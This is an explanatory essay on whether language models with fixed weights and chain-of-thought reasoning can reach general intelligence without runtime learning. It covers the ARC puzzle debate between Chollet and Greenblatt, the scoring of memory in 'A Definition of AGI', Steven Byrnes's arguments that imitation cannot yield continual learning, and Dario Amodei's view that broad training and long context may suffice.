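# Whether a Language Model with Chain-of-Thought Can Act as a General Intelligence Without Learning at Runtime

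## What the question asks: fixed weights, written reasoning and general intelligence

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are built by adding software around such a model. Developers train the model for months and then usually stop. The version the public uses has fixed internal numbers, called weights, so nothing a user tells it changes them. People keep learning throughout their lives, and researchers disagree about whether this difference prevents language models from becoming general intelligences. Some expect it to matter little, because a model can write out its reasoning, read it back and continue from there, and a machine with enough scratch paper can in principle carry out any computation. Others argue that scratch paper is of little use to a system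 that cannot gain new understanding by using it, and that such understanding requires changes inside the network itself.

### How a language model works in use

Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, which together determine how it turns input into output. Text enters the network as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. To produce each new token, the network runs once through a fixed number of layers, which is called a forward pass. Each layer computes a new list of numbers for every token, drawing on the lists of earlier tokens, and the last layer produces a probability for each entry in the vocabulary. Software picks an entry, adds it to the text and starts the next forward pass, so a reply of 500 tokens takes 500 passes.

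A model's context window is the text it can read at once, including the user's request, any documents the user supplies and whatever the model has written so far. The essay *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* mentions windows of a million tokens and more, which is room for several novels. To avoid recomputing everything for every earlier token at each pass, the system stores the results it will need for later tokens. This store is called the KV cache, after the "keys" and "values" it contains. As the AI researcher Andrew Lampinen (2026) explains in *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, the cache normally covers only the present document. If a user returns to the same subject the next day, the model has no record of the first conversation unless a memory feature kept notes on it.

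Within the network, results pass only upward through the layers, a restriction that has become important in the debate. Participants in the discussion under *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026), an essay by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, agree, for example, that what layer 7 computes at the 12th token cannot reach layer 4 at the 72nd. The layers therefore limit the serial depth of a single pass, meaning the number of computing steps that can follow one another. Chain of thought gets around this limit by having the model write intermediate text before it answers. Each token it writes carries some information from the top layer back to the bottom, where the next pass can build on it. If each layer counts as one step, a network with 100 layers that writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning can perform about 100,000 steps in sequence instead of 100. But each token reduces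 a rich internal state to a single word or word fragment.

The weights come from several stages of training. Pretraining is imitation learning, in which the network predicts the next token in a large body of mostly human text. After each batch, an optimisation procedure adjusts the weights to make the token the writer used more probable. In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the model makes its own attempts at a task, a scoring procedure rates them (for example, by checking whether a program passes its tests), and the update makes the better attempts more probable. Because the model is trained on a score instead of on text somebody has already written, reinforcement learning can strengthen habits, such as checking an intermediate result or leaving a reminder for later, in a form that no human text displays. Both kinds of training change the weights, and both normally end before the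 model goes into use.

### The border of runtime learning

Runtime learning means changing a model's weights while it is in use, based on the data it processes. A frozen model has weights that do not change during use. It can still answer the same question differently on Monday and Tuesday, because the software can supply different text along with the question.

| Case | What changes | How long the change lasts | Runtime learning? |
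|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot saves a user's favourite colour in a database and looks it up next week | A record outside the model | Until someone deletes it | No |
| A coding agent loads a company's codebase into its context window | The context window and KV cache | Until the session ends | No |
| A developer retrains the model every few months and releases the result as a new version | The weights, between periods of use | Until the next version | No |
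| A system adjusts its weights after each task it finishes | The weights, during use | Through all later tasks | Yes |

A system learns at runtime if its weights change while it is in use, however briefly the change lasts. The note about the colour may last for years, but it does not change the model's weights. The survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) describes test-time training, in which a system updates some of its weights while working on a problem. This is runtime learning even if the system discards the update five minutes later.

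Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, make nearly the same distinctions but use the terms differently. For them "continual learning" covers three levels: information that builds up in the context window during a session, information in an external store that survives from one session to the next, and changes to the system's own parameters. After turn *t* of session *s*, a system has an internal state *z*<sub>*s,t*</sub>, and its answer to an input *x* is drawn from a probability distribution *p*(· | *z*<sub>*s,t*</sub>, *x*). The levels differ in which parts of *z* can change. The paper calls a system "frozen" only if no part of *z* changes, so that its output depends on *x* alone. It also excludes new releases and one-off fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of data) from continual learning, because the researchers consider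 neither a continuous and autonomous adaptation to experience.

A chatbot with a memory feature is a continual learner by their usage, but in the wider debate it is a model with fixed weights and access to saved notes. People who disagree about whether deployed models learn may therefore be describing the same product.

The special place given to the weights is also open to question. Lampinen calls the boundary between learning in context and learning in the weights artificial. Animals also have distinct learning systems, but these overlap in time, since changes at a synapse can operate over milliseconds or over a lifetime. One participant in the discussion under Byrnes's essay goes further and sees little difference in principle between an updated weight and an updated KV cache, since the next forward pass draws on both. Byrnes replies that the model, with its weights unchanged, has to interpret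 the cached material all over again at every pass. The border in the table is still useful because it marks something engineers can check. The dispute is over whether it also marks the limit of what a system can come to understand.

### Whether learning in context is learning

A language model given three worked examples of an unfamiliar task in its context window will often do the fourth correctly. OpenAI's researchers drew attention to this ability, now called in-context learning, with GPT-3 in 2020. *When Context Sticks* (2026) summarises the interpretation that came with it as two loops. In the outer loop, training adjusts the weights over a broad range of tasks. In the inner loop, during use, the examples in the context shift the network's internal activity towards the task, while the weights stay fixed. On this reading, pretraining is a kind of meta-learning, in which training on many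 tasks gives the model a way of learning new ones.

Textbooks are ambiguous about whether the inner loop is learning. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) introduces it as learning that occurs during inference (running a trained model), but adds that it can be viewed as an efficient way to activate knowledge from pretraining. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls it an exciting new type of learning, but explains it as activating the right part of what the parameters already hold. Activating knowledge differs from learning, just as reminding a retired chemist of a reaction differs from teaching it to a ten-year-old.

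The dispute was sharpest over a few days in June 2024. In *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, who had devised a set of puzzles called ARC (later ARC-AGI) to resist memorisation. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of small coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule, but the rules need only notions that a small child has, such as counting, symmetry and what makes an object. Language models did badly at them. Chollet argued that a model in ordinary use is "frozen" and does "static inference", meaning that it fetches and runs a stored solution program rather than putting together a new one. He gave the example of the Caesar cipher, which shifts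 each letter of a message by a fixed number of places. He said models could handle shifts of three or five, which are common online, but failed at nine.

The best ARC results at the time came from a team around Jack Cole, whose small model reached about 35%. The team fine-tuned its weights separately on each test puzzle, and without that step, Chollet said, the score fell to 1 or 2%. Patel countered with a Google result in which Gemini 1.5, given a grammar and a dictionary in its context window, could translate a language with fewer than 200 living speakers. Chollet assumed that the model had reused a suitable template from its training data. It is hard to see what in-context result could count against that reply, which is one reason ARC, with its deliberately novel rules, became the test case.

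Six days after the interview Ryan Greenblatt (2024), in *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o*, reported a score of 50% on the public test set with an OpenAI model whose weights he had not touched. GPT-4o wrote about 5,000 Python programs per puzzle as guesses at the rule. Greenblatt ran them on the examples, took the 12 most promising, showed the model what these had actually produced and had it write some 3,000 revisions. A majority vote among the programs that got every example right then chose up to three answers to submit. He argued that this result makes it impossible to hold all of the following claims at once:

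- A modest score on ARC, say 50%, requires at least a little learning at runtime on each puzzle.
- Picking the best of a few thousand programs is not itself learning in the usual sense.
- Current language models never learn at runtime.

Greenblatt gave up the claim that models never learn. He reasoned that selection alone could not explain the score, because even the best of 6,000 random Python programs would solve nothing. The model's guesses must have been close to the right rule before selection, and it could only have got that rule from the examples in its context.

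One commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o* pointed out that the public test puzzles were on GitHub and so probably in GPT-4o's training data. Greenblatt later topped the leaderboard for puzzles that were not public, which largely answers this objection. Another objection was that a human had studied the benchmark and devised the strategy, and the model had only carried it out. Greenblatt agreed that the human deserved some of the credit, but replied that a child left alone in the woods would not learn to program either. A third commenter gave a more charitable version of Chollet's view, in which models do search for new programs in context, but too shallowly to get far from what they have stored.

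That version seems the right one to argue about. Chollet himself told Patel that pattern matching and true reasoning lie on a spectrum, and Greenblatt wrote that GPT-4o's learning within a context was much less competent than a typical human's. The experiment refutes the claim that a frozen model can never learn within a context, but it doesn't establish how much such a model can learn or how long the gain lasts.

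Chollet's position changed within the year. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, scored 75.7% on a semi-private set of ARC puzzles, and 87.5% with 172 times the computing power. Willison (2024) quotes Chollet as saying that o3 showed "novel task adaptation ability never seen before in the GPT-family models". The forum page *Francois Chollet on why LLMs won't scale to AGI* includes a longer passage in which he suggests that o3 builds its own program for each puzzle and that the chain of thought is the program. He was partly guessing at how o3 worked, and OpenAI had trained it on the public ARC training puzzles. Still, he now listed fine-tuning on the test puzzle as only one of several ways to recombine knowledge at test time, so on this account a model could adapt to a novel puzzle without any change to its weights.

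### What counts as general intelligence

Experiments can't settle all of the disagreement, because the parties mean different things by "general". Many people define general intelligence by the range of work a system can do. Greenblatt uses "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) for AI that could massively accelerate research and development. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly considered a threshold of $100 billion in profit. Under such definitions, learning matters only as a means to doing the work. If a frozen model can do the work from what it already knows and what fits in its context window, it doesn't matter whether it learned anything. Lampinen similarly notes that models have reached new insights, even though a mathematician may pick up a new field more efficiently than a language model does.

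Chollet rejects this outright. Patel asked him whether AI would still be memorising if it had replaced every remote worker and was producing trillions of dollars of output. Chollet said it could be, as long as the situations it met stayed within a fixed range. An insect can live very successfully on behaviour written into its genes if its surroundings don't change. He defines general intelligence as the ability to take on any problem or skill and master it quickly from very little data. The space of possible skills is infinite and the world keeps changing, so no stock of skills, however large, amounts to general intelligence. By this definition, a frozen model qualifies only to the extent that it learns in context. The definition does not specify where the new skill has to be stored.

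*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) treats memory as a separate component of general intelligence. It defines AGI as matching the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and divides that into ten abilities drawn from the psychology of human intelligence, each worth 10%. GPT-4 scored 27% overall and GPT-5 scored 57%. Both models scored zero on long-term memory storage, the ability to take in new information from recent experience and keep it, such as the name of someone met yesterday. Another of the ten, on-the-spot reasoning, is closer to what Chollet has in mind. GPT-5 got 7 of the 10 points there, but none for "adaptation", which means inferring an unstated rule from repeated right-or-wrong feedback.

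"A Definition of AGI" describes long context windows and searchable databases as "capability contortions" when they are used in place of memory. A practitioner can load an entire codebase into the window, but this is costly, can overload the model's attention, and, the paper argues, fails for tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. The paper suggests a memory module that keeps adjusting the weights. Because the workarounds don't count as memory, a frozen model that was perfect in every other respect would score 90% on the paper's scale. The paper treats "Replacement AI", which does almost all tasks better and more cheaply than people, as a separate category that could arrive before or after AGI, so a system might replace human workers and still not qualify as AGI because it lacks memory.

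Researchers disagree about whether 10% is the right deduction for having no lasting memory. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, doubts that a system that retains nothing across sessions should be called generally intelligent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) rescores the same data with averages that do not let strengths make up for weaknesses. For example, GPT-5's four working-memory scores of 100, 0, 25 and 50 have an ordinary average of about 44. Their geometric mean, which multiplies the scores instead of adding them, is strictly zero because one score is zero. The published figure is 1.9, which results from replacing the zero with a tiny positive number. Hendrycks and colleagues partly agree. They warn that a system at 90% with no memory storage would suffer from a kind of amnesia, and they recommend reporting the whole profile. Test results cannot settle which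 average to use, because that choice is a judgement about what intelligence is for.

### What a network can express, what training finds and what it costs

Even if everyone agreed on a definition of general intelligence, a frozen model's failure on an unfamiliar task that a general intelligence should manage could have different explanations. There may be no setting of the weights that would let a network of this design do the task, whatever it wrote down along the way. A suitable setting may exist, but training does not find it. Or the model may be able to do the task, but only with more computation than anyone will pay for. People on both sides of the debate tend to switch between these explanations.

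Mathematical proofs show that a network of the usual type can carry out any computation if it can write and reread enough intermediate text. *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*, a 2024 essay, rightly concludes that we therefore cannot rule out general reasoning as impossible for this architecture, but that a model trained to predict text will not necessarily have acquired it. Byrnes accepts the mathematical result but considers it trivial. A model could step through the operations of a Turing machine, the textbook idealisation of a computer, without understanding what the machine was computing.

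What training finds is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between imitation and reinforcement learning. The participant who likened the KV cache to updated weights was unsure whether pretraining would build the circuitry needed to form new concepts in context. He thought reinforcement learning could select for it, though inefficiently. A failed test is evidence about a particular training run and may not reveal a limit of the architecture. For example, o3, another model in the GPT line, scored 75.7% on ARC after low scores in 2024 had seemed to show such a limit.

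Cost is the easiest of the three to overlook. Greenblatt's method used over 1,000 times as much computation per puzzle as earlier work, and development cost about $40,000. Each doubling of the number of programs added roughly three percentage points to the score. By his rough extrapolation, a score of 70%, which he guessed was near the level of ordinary online workers, would have taken about two million programs per puzzle. A capability that expensive matters to hardly anyone except theorists. Such prices can fall fast, however. When o3 appeared six months after his experiment, Greenblatt estimated that it matched those online workers on the semi-private puzzles for about $20 per puzzle. *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* raises a related worry about speed. A model that relies on an outside tool must use many forward passes to describe the request, wait, and then read the result, much as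 a computer that has run out of working memory must keep going to the disk.

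## The case that a frozen model is limited by the procedures it learned

The ceiling argument is that a frozen model can do no better than the procedures it learned in training. It also starts from the amount of computation required. Steven Byrnes made the argument at length in his 2026 essay on imitation learning, but he had developed part of it years earlier in a post about GPT-3. He rated his confidence in that post as very low, and in 2023 he added a notice telling readers not to assume that he still agreed with most of it. The later essay still uses one of the post's points, that a network that can emulate an algorithm may be unable to run it with a reasonable amount of computation.

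### Emulating an algorithm and running it

Byrnes's example was Monte Carlo tree search, which DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero uses to look ahead. The program explores lines of play from the current position, tracks how well each one turns out, and explores the promising ones further. DeepMind's engineers wrote this search by hand rather than having a network learn it during training.

A recurrent neural network, which passes a stored state from each step to the next, could in principle do the same search, because with suitable weights it can carry out any computation. According to Byrnes, the network would have to use chips that perform huge numbers of multiplications in parallel to imitate a serial computer, and then use the imitated computer to run tree search, a task that itself suits parallel hardware. He guessed that the result might be a million times less efficient than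 the engineers' version, a gap too wide for a year or two of faster chips to close. He also based this guess on the assumption that training would find the right weights at all.

Byrnes first made the claim about neural networks in general, then narrowed it after a discussion with readers. The narrower claim is that any particular architecture can do some kinds of information processing only with exorbitant resources. This is hard to deny, but it matters only if general intelligence needs one of those kinds. Byrnes thought it might need a search through internal models of how things in the world come about, which people seem to do when they stare at a picture until they suddenly see a camouflaged animal. He expected a transformer, the type of network behind nearly all language models, to approximate a short stretch of such a search, and only within the range that its training data covered.

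He illustrated the consequence with quantum capacitance, a specialised concept from the physics of small electronic devices. He thought a model would learn to use the term properly after reading many texts that used it. He doubted that a model could do so after a single good explanation, and doubted even more that it could have invented the concept. He accepted that a model can adjust its internal activity quickly and flexibly in response to what it reads, but he expected this to take it at most a couple of steps beyond the concepts that people already use often.

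The same post described the fixed number of layers as a limit on how long a model can deliberate. Models have since overcome that limit by writing out their reasoning, and the 2026 essay's argument does not depend on it.

### Three marks of real continual learning

The later essay starts from systems that everyone agrees can learn. One is the deep Q-network, which DeepMind built in 2013 to play Atari video games. It takes in the pixels on the screen and estimates, for each action *a* available in a situation *s*, the total reward that will follow. This estimate is written *Q*(*s*, *a*). Suppose the network acts, receives a reward *r* and finds itself in a new situation *s′*. A better estimate of what the action was worth is then

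*r* + γ max<sub>*a′*</sub> *Q*(*s′*, *a′*),

which is the reward just received plus the network's own best estimate of what comes next, with γ, a number slightly below 1, making later rewards count for less. The update rule, called temporal-difference learning, changes the weights so that *Q*(*s*, *a*) moves towards this value. The network also trains on samples from a pool of stored past episodes, and Google reported that its performance deteriorated severely when researchers switched this feature off.

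Google's *From Pixels to Actions* (2015) describes a network that learned to play Breakout, a game in which the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, without being shown how. The network learned to dig a tunnel at one end of the wall so that the ball would knock out bricks from behind.

Byrnes identifies three features of "real" continual learning in his central examples, which are the deep Q-network, AlphaZero and the human brain over a lifetime. First, they acquire knowledge as well as information, meaning that they can learn new ways of thinking about the world in addition to keeping track of what is happening in it. Second, they have an enormous capacity to keep learning, with each thing learned serving as a foundation for the next. The two programs, for example, start from random weights and reach expert play. Third, they can work out things that nothing in their surroundings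 already displays, such as the tunnel strategy in Breakout or, for humans, language, mathematics and science.

He thinks people who work with language models tend to see only a problem of lost information, which they propose to solve with longer context windows and better notes. He writes that no system of notes would give a 15-year-old what 20 years of growing into a world expert would, and that no context window can turn GPT-2 into GPT-5. The second comparison is weaker because the two models also differ in design and scale, so one could not expect runtime learning to turn GPT-2 into GPT-5 either.

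The three marks are hard to meet. A reader of the essay imagined someone who learns metalworking from a blacksmith one day and violin-making from a luthier the next, then makes a metal violin without help, but never explores or experiments. The reader would call this person a continual learner. Whether the person meets Byrnes's third mark is doubtful, since the apprentice only combines what others have demonstrated. Most employers would still be very happy with such an apprentice, so a system could fall short of Byrnes's standard and still meet definitions of general intelligence based only on the work done.

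Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed also call for continued learning, but for a different reason. In the Sequoia Capital podcast episode *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, they argue that the world is vastly more complex than any agent, so an agent must continuously update its approximations of it. Byrnes's argument is about building new understanding, and it would apply even if the world never changed.

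### A transformer watches Breakout

In Byrnes's main thought experiment, a deep Q-network starts with random weights and learns Breakout over a million steps. A transformer trains on the record of the Q-network's play by predicting each next move, just as a language model trains on text. After training, the transformer's weights stay fixed, and it plays alone by repeatedly producing the most likely next move.

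The player in the record keeps improving, so a perfect imitation would keep improving too. Byrnes says the frozen copy won't improve over the next 10 million moves to the point where it plays far better than its teacher ever did in the record, and in quite different ways. He says this holds even with a context window large enough for all 10 million moves.

Byrnes accepts that imitation can capture a learner at a given moment. He says language models are good at imitating an ordinary person, Joe, as he is today, or as he would be after a month of studying introductory category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics. But he says they cannot imitate the process of learning that takes Joe through the month, or at least not in a way that would extend to someone who spends years building a field absent from the training data. The same distinction came up when a critic told Byrnes that it would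 be easy to train a model to copy AlphaZero, because AlphaZero's complicated machinery is needed only to start from nothing. A model could copy how AlphaZero plays at one stage of its development, but the copy would not include whatever would have made AlphaZero stronger a week later.

Byrnes uses an ideal imitator, which would pass the Breakout test, to show where he thinks a real one fails. The ideal imitator uses Solomonoff induction, a mathematical idealisation of prediction that considers every possible computer program as an explanation of the data. In the simplest version, a program that is ℓ bits long starts with a weight of 2<sup>−ℓ</sup>, so shorter programs count for more. The method discards programs that contradict the data and averages the predictions of the rest according to their weights. One of the programs it considers is the deep Q-network itself, including its update rule.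 No actual computer can carry out the method, because there are infinitely many programs to run and no general way to tell which will ever produce an output.

| | Solomonoff induction | Training a transformer to predict moves |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis space (the candidates) | Every computable procedure | Whatever a forward pass can do, under any weights that training might produce |
| Target | The deep Q-network, including its update rule | The same |
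| Limit reached with ever more data | The deep Q-network | The forward pass that comes closest to it |

More data can narrow down the transformer's candidate hypotheses but never adds a new one. One reader asked Byrnes whether in-context learning was a poor approximation to Bayesian inference, the ideal way of revising beliefs as evidence arrives, or a good approximation that eventually runs out of room. Byrnes replied that Bayesian inference is limited by its hypothesis space, and that the true hypothesis here is far outside that space, however long the context is.

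Byrnes considers it impractical for training to search through learning algorithms until it finds a good one and builds that into the network. Running even one learning algorithm at scale takes a lot of compute, and a search would mean running a great many. He estimates that the more ambitious searches in the research literature cover about 100 bits of choices, equivalent to a dozen characters of plain text, whereas the source code of a learning algorithm runs to many pages. He concludes that the only practical way to know what a large learning algorithm will have become after millions of steps is to run it for millions of steps, with code that changes the weights, rather than have a frozen model imitate it.

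Byrnes addresses chain of thought in a footnote, where he says that readers may replace "a forward pass" with 10,000 passes of written reasoning and nothing in the essay changes. He doesn't explain why. The substitution enlarges the set of candidates in the table, but each is still a procedure with fixed weights, and he evidently believes that the deep Q-network is still far outside that set.

Serial depth alone can hardly be the reason. A 100-layer network can perform a million sequential steps in 10,000 passes. A million updates of a deep Q-network take more steps than that, because each update runs forwards and backwards through the Q-network's layers, but a chain of thought ten or a hundred times longer would be enough. Storage is a more serious obstacle. The 2015 deep Q-network had about 1.7 million weights, and one update can change all of them. A transformer that wrote out every changed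 weight in its chain of thought would have to write more than a trillion numbers over a million updates.

But an imitator could keep a short written account of what has worked, such as "aim at the left edge until a gap opens", and revise it as it plays, instead of copying its teacher's weights. It is disputed whether such text can substitute for changed weights. Byrnes mostly asserts that it can't, though he accepts that learning in context can imitate a small number of weight updates. One reader complained that Byrnes never says in the essay how small this number is or what determines it, and saw no reason why a large enough context couldn't simulate the whole learning process. Byrnes replied that the second half of the essay was his argument and he had nothing to add. He told another reader that an awful lot can happen in millions of steps, including things that build on one another.

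### The sealed data centre and the man from 30,000 BC

Two further thought experiments concern understanding. The first borrows a phrase from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who has described the AI he expects as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Byrnes imagines a country of human geniuses sealed off from the outside world for 100 years, with a virtual reality to live in. By the end, they would have developed new sciences, new schools of philosophy and new ways of thinking.

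To do the same, language models with fixed weights would have to build later discoveries on earlier ones that exist only in their context windows. Byrnes considers an easier case, in which someone gives a model a giant textbook of a science wildly different from anything in its training data. He asks whether the model could understand the field, criticise it and build on it, and answers "absolutely not". If he is right, longer context windows would not be enough for models to reach the later discoveries in the sealed century.

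He is willing to suppose that future models could match what the human geniuses would do in one minute. He explained to a reader that he grants this mainly because a minute is too short for anyone to build and absorb new concepts. He thinks the human advantage grows with time, so a short test would tend to miss it.

Some readers thought Byrnes was too generous to the humans. One pointed out that babies sealed in a box for a century wouldn't even learn to speak, since people need data too. That is true, but Byrnes's geniuses are adults with a world to experiment in. A deep Q-network likewise needs a game to play, though not a record of someone playing it well. The same reader said an ordinary person would be just as lost in front of the alien textbook. That is surely right for the first few weeks. Byrnes claims that the person, unlike the frozen model, could make progress after some years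 of study.

The other thought experiment comes from the comments. A reader asked why a system would not count as a continual learner if it kept adding to a database, perhaps until the database held the "actionable knowledge" of 1,000 textbooks nobody has written yet. Byrnes replied by imagining Grog, an adult from 30,000 BC, who is given such a database covering today's science and asked to invent a cheaper solid-state lidar, a device that measures distances with laser light. Grog looks up a rule from a laser safety manual about pulse durations and diffusely reflected beams, but he doesn't know what a laser, a pulse or a nanosecond is. Every other entry is just as hard for him to understand. He would need years of study before he could use the database.

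The reader objected that language models, unlike Grog, already understand lasers and nearly everything else people have written about. Byrnes agreed, and said this is why the problem seldom shows. He asked the reader to imagine waking from hibernation in 2100 with a database of sciences that don't yet exist and an order to engineer a device no one today has conceived of. The reader, he said, would be as helpless as Grog. Byrnes argued that humanity understands more now than it did 1,000 years ago, and that it can't have gained that understanding by looking up facts.

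Grog makes a good case against databases, which supply a passage to someone who may be unable to follow it, but he tells us less about long contexts. The same reader pointed out that textbooks aren't mere lists of facts, and a student who works through one in order meets each term before needing it. Another reader found that Claude did much better with a book when the whole text went through its context window. It then seemed to learn the material as well as a person would, but when it could only look passages up, it performed like someone who owns the book but hasn't read it. This is one user's impression, and the books may have covered material Claude already knew. Still, it suggests that the alien textbook is the better test of Byrnes's view, because the model gets to read all of it.

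### Three claims of increasing strength

A reader complained that the essay switched between discussing models that have only had pretraining and the models people use, which have also had reinforcement learning. Byrnes admitted that he had been sloppy and separated several claims. The essay's argument depends on three of them.

The weakest claim is the one in the title, that a model cannot acquire continual learning by imitation. It covers pretraining and any other method that trains a network to copy a learner's behaviour. Researchers have tried this by training transformers on the learning histories of other agents, a technique called algorithm distillation, but Byrnes doesn't believe their results. A convincing counterexample would be a frozen imitator that kept discovering better strategies after its teacher's record ended.

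He then claims that a model cannot acquire continual learning by meta-learning either, including through reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, the main method behind current reasoning models. He says this broader claim is what really follows from his conclusion that one has to run a learning algorithm to know its results, because that conclusion is not specific to imitation.

The strongest claim is Byrnes's view that a language model will "crash and burn" if its context window contains many complex, interrelated concepts that were absent from its pretraining data, even if somebody else has worked them out. In his view, a model can use a set of concepts fluently only if nearly all of them are in its weights, which requires many examples of their proper use during training. If this is so, the model could not use a new science even if it received one ready-made, regardless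 of how it was trained or how good its notes were. This is also the easiest of the three claims to test, because an experimenter can write a textbook of unfamiliar concepts and see what the model does with it, without waiting 100 years.

Byrnes warns readers that he is not claiming that language models are dumb or that they cannot scale to superintelligence. He expects somebody to invent continual learning for machines sooner or later, as a learning algorithm with its own code for changing weights. A language model that regularly trained on its own output would count as a continual learner by his standard. He doubts that such a system could get useful new concepts into its weights without outside help, but he treats that as a separate question.

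Byrnes also does not predict that frozen models will fail at long and difficult work. One reader suggested that ten years ago the same argument would have ruled out a model that does eight hours of expert programming, which involves navigating unfamiliar code. Byrnes replied that such work doesn't require learning. He argued that someone who had read two billion lines of code, which he estimated would take 100 years of reading day and night, could do it by combining familiar things in new ways. He compared this to picturing a fuzzy pink microphone falling from a helicopter into a football stadium full of bunnies, which anyone can do without learning anything first.

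This reply protects the argument from much of the evidence against it, but makes the argument harder to test. Nearly any success can be explained afterward as recombination unless we can say in advance which tasks need new concepts. The essay gives extreme examples, such as an entire science unlike any other, but no way to judge the cases in between. It would be fairest to hold Byrnes to the strongest claim, which does commit him to a prediction.

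### Whether the fault lies with the transformer

One critic agreed that a frozen transformer could not continue the deep Q-network's learning, but blamed the architecture. Learning is sequential because a learner tests a hypothesis, corrects it and tests again, so each correction depends on the one before. Within a forward pass, results move only from lower layers to higher ones, so a transformer with *D* layers can carry out at most on the order of *D* steps of gradient descent, the standard procedure for correcting weights, however much text is in its context. This would be true whatever method set the weights. A network with the right kind of recurrent state would not have this limit, and the critic saw no obvious reason why imitation could not teach it a learning rule, since such rules repeat the same operation.

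The limit on depth applies to a model that only reads, but chain of thought gets around it. Even the copy in the Breakout example takes its own moves as input, though each move is one of four actions and so carries at most two bits. Written reasoning carries far more information, so the objection applies more strongly to the Breakout copy than to a current language model.

Recurrent networks can learn small learning rules by imitation. One reader trained such a network to copy a standard strategy for the multi-armed bandit problem, where a player repeatedly chooses among slot machines with unknown payouts. The strategy picks the machine with the highest average payout so far plus a bonus for machines it has seldom tried. The training runs lasted 50 steps, but the trained network kept learning successfully up to step 100. So a network can learn a procedure by imitation and keep using it successfully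 for longer than the demonstrations lasted. But this strategy only has to remember a count and an average for each machine, far less than the 1.7 million weights of a deep Q-network.

Byrnes grants that even a large recurrent network could, in principle, imitate another learning algorithm. A billion numbers in its state could represent the other algorithm's billion weights, and its ordinary operation could imitate the updates to them. But he has a "rather strong belief" that this will never happen in any way that matters for AGI, because training would not find such a solution and running it would take many orders of magnitude more compute than running the original algorithm. This is an engineering judgement, and he offers no proof of it.

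Byrnes made a larger concession to another critic, who argued that imitation could be used to train a system that also updates its own weights while in use. He agreed that if developers had already written down a family of continual learning algorithms, imitation could in principle identify the one that matched a given teacher. But he denies that imitation can supply the updating when the design leaves it out. On that reading, the problem is that the weights are frozen, and Byrnes's position is not far from that of the critic who blames the transformer.

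### Whether reinforcement learning changes the argument

Byrnes counts reinforcement learning among the real learning algorithms. Unlike imitation, it can find strategies that nobody demonstrated, as the deep Q-network did. But for language models, reinforcement learning normally ends before release, and so does this kind of discovery. Training a model with reinforcement learning therefore does not by itself show that the model can keep learning that way after release.

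Reinforcement learning does weaken one part of the case. In the Breakout example, the transformer must reproduce a specific foreign learning algorithm, and much of the example's force comes from how badly suited a transformer is to that job. Reinforcement learning has no such target. It strengthens any internal procedure that leads to a higher score, including ways of learning from context that suit a transformer and resemble neither a deep Q-network nor a brain. Such a procedure would avoid the overhead of emulation. Byrnes can still object that learning algorithms are hard to search for, and he believes that nothing held in a context window can do what millions of weight changes do.

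Another reader asked whether training on longer tasks might overcome this limitation. For a competition problem or a short program, a model can rely mostly on what its weights already contain. The longer a task runs, the more a model gains by learning along the way, and the more strongly reinforcement favours whatever in the network lets it do so. Byrnes's second claim implies that the gains from this pressure will stop well short of real continual learning, but he doesn't estimate where.

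## The case that broad training and long context are enough

Many people who build language models are less worried than Byrnes about what a frozen model can learn. They mostly ask whether a model with fixed weights can start an ordinary job as a newcomer and become as useful as an experienced employee. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* traces much of the recent argument to June 2025, when Dwarkesh Patel called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem" for language models. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, later agreed with him. Dario Amodei is the best-known person who disagrees.

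### Amodei's two kinds of learning

Patel questioned Amodei about this in February 2026, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Amodei answered that training already supplies most of what a worker needs. He said a pretrained model has more knowledge of samurai, baseball and low-pass filters than he does, and he thinks such breadth might by itself make models better than people at everything. In his view, the model can learn the rest, such as a particular employer's habits, from its context window. He described this in-context learning as like human learning on the job, "but a little weaker and a little short term". He said a million tokens would take him days or weeks to read.

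Patel questioned this because AI companies pay for purpose-built environments in which models practise using Slack or a web browser, and a model that could learn on the job shouldn't need them. Amodei replied that Anthropic doesn't build such environments to cover every skill, just as nobody pretrains a model to know one particular web page. As he remembers it, GPT-1 was trained on about a billion words of fiction and did badly on other kinds of text, and models began to generalise when OpenAI trained GPT-2 on pages from all over the internet. He recalls giving a model a list of house prices and floor areas and watching it continue the pattern, in effect doing a linear regression, though not very well. He expects reinforcement learning to generalise in the same way as its tasks spread from mathematics competitions to code and beyond.

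Amodei accepts that there is a puzzle, because models train on trillions of words and no person sees that many. His tentative answer is that pretraining gives a model some of what evolution gave people, since a network starts from random weights while a baby's brain already has much of its wiring. He places pretraining and reinforcement learning somewhere between evolution and human learning, and in-context learning somewhere between a person's long-term and short-term learning. If that is right, we can infer little from the inefficiency of training about how well a model will do in its first six months at a company.

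Amodei told Patel that the two kinds of learning "may just be enough" for the country of geniuses, but that he didn't know for sure and there might be gaps. He was more confident that they would get most of the way there and bring in trillions of dollars of revenue. He also said that Anthropic was working on continual learning and had a good chance of solving it within a year or two. One idea he mentioned was a longer context, so a solution in his sense need not change any weights. Patel asked when an AI that had worked with him for six months would be as good as a human editor who had done the same. Amodei put the chance at roughly even within one to three years and at least 95% within ten.

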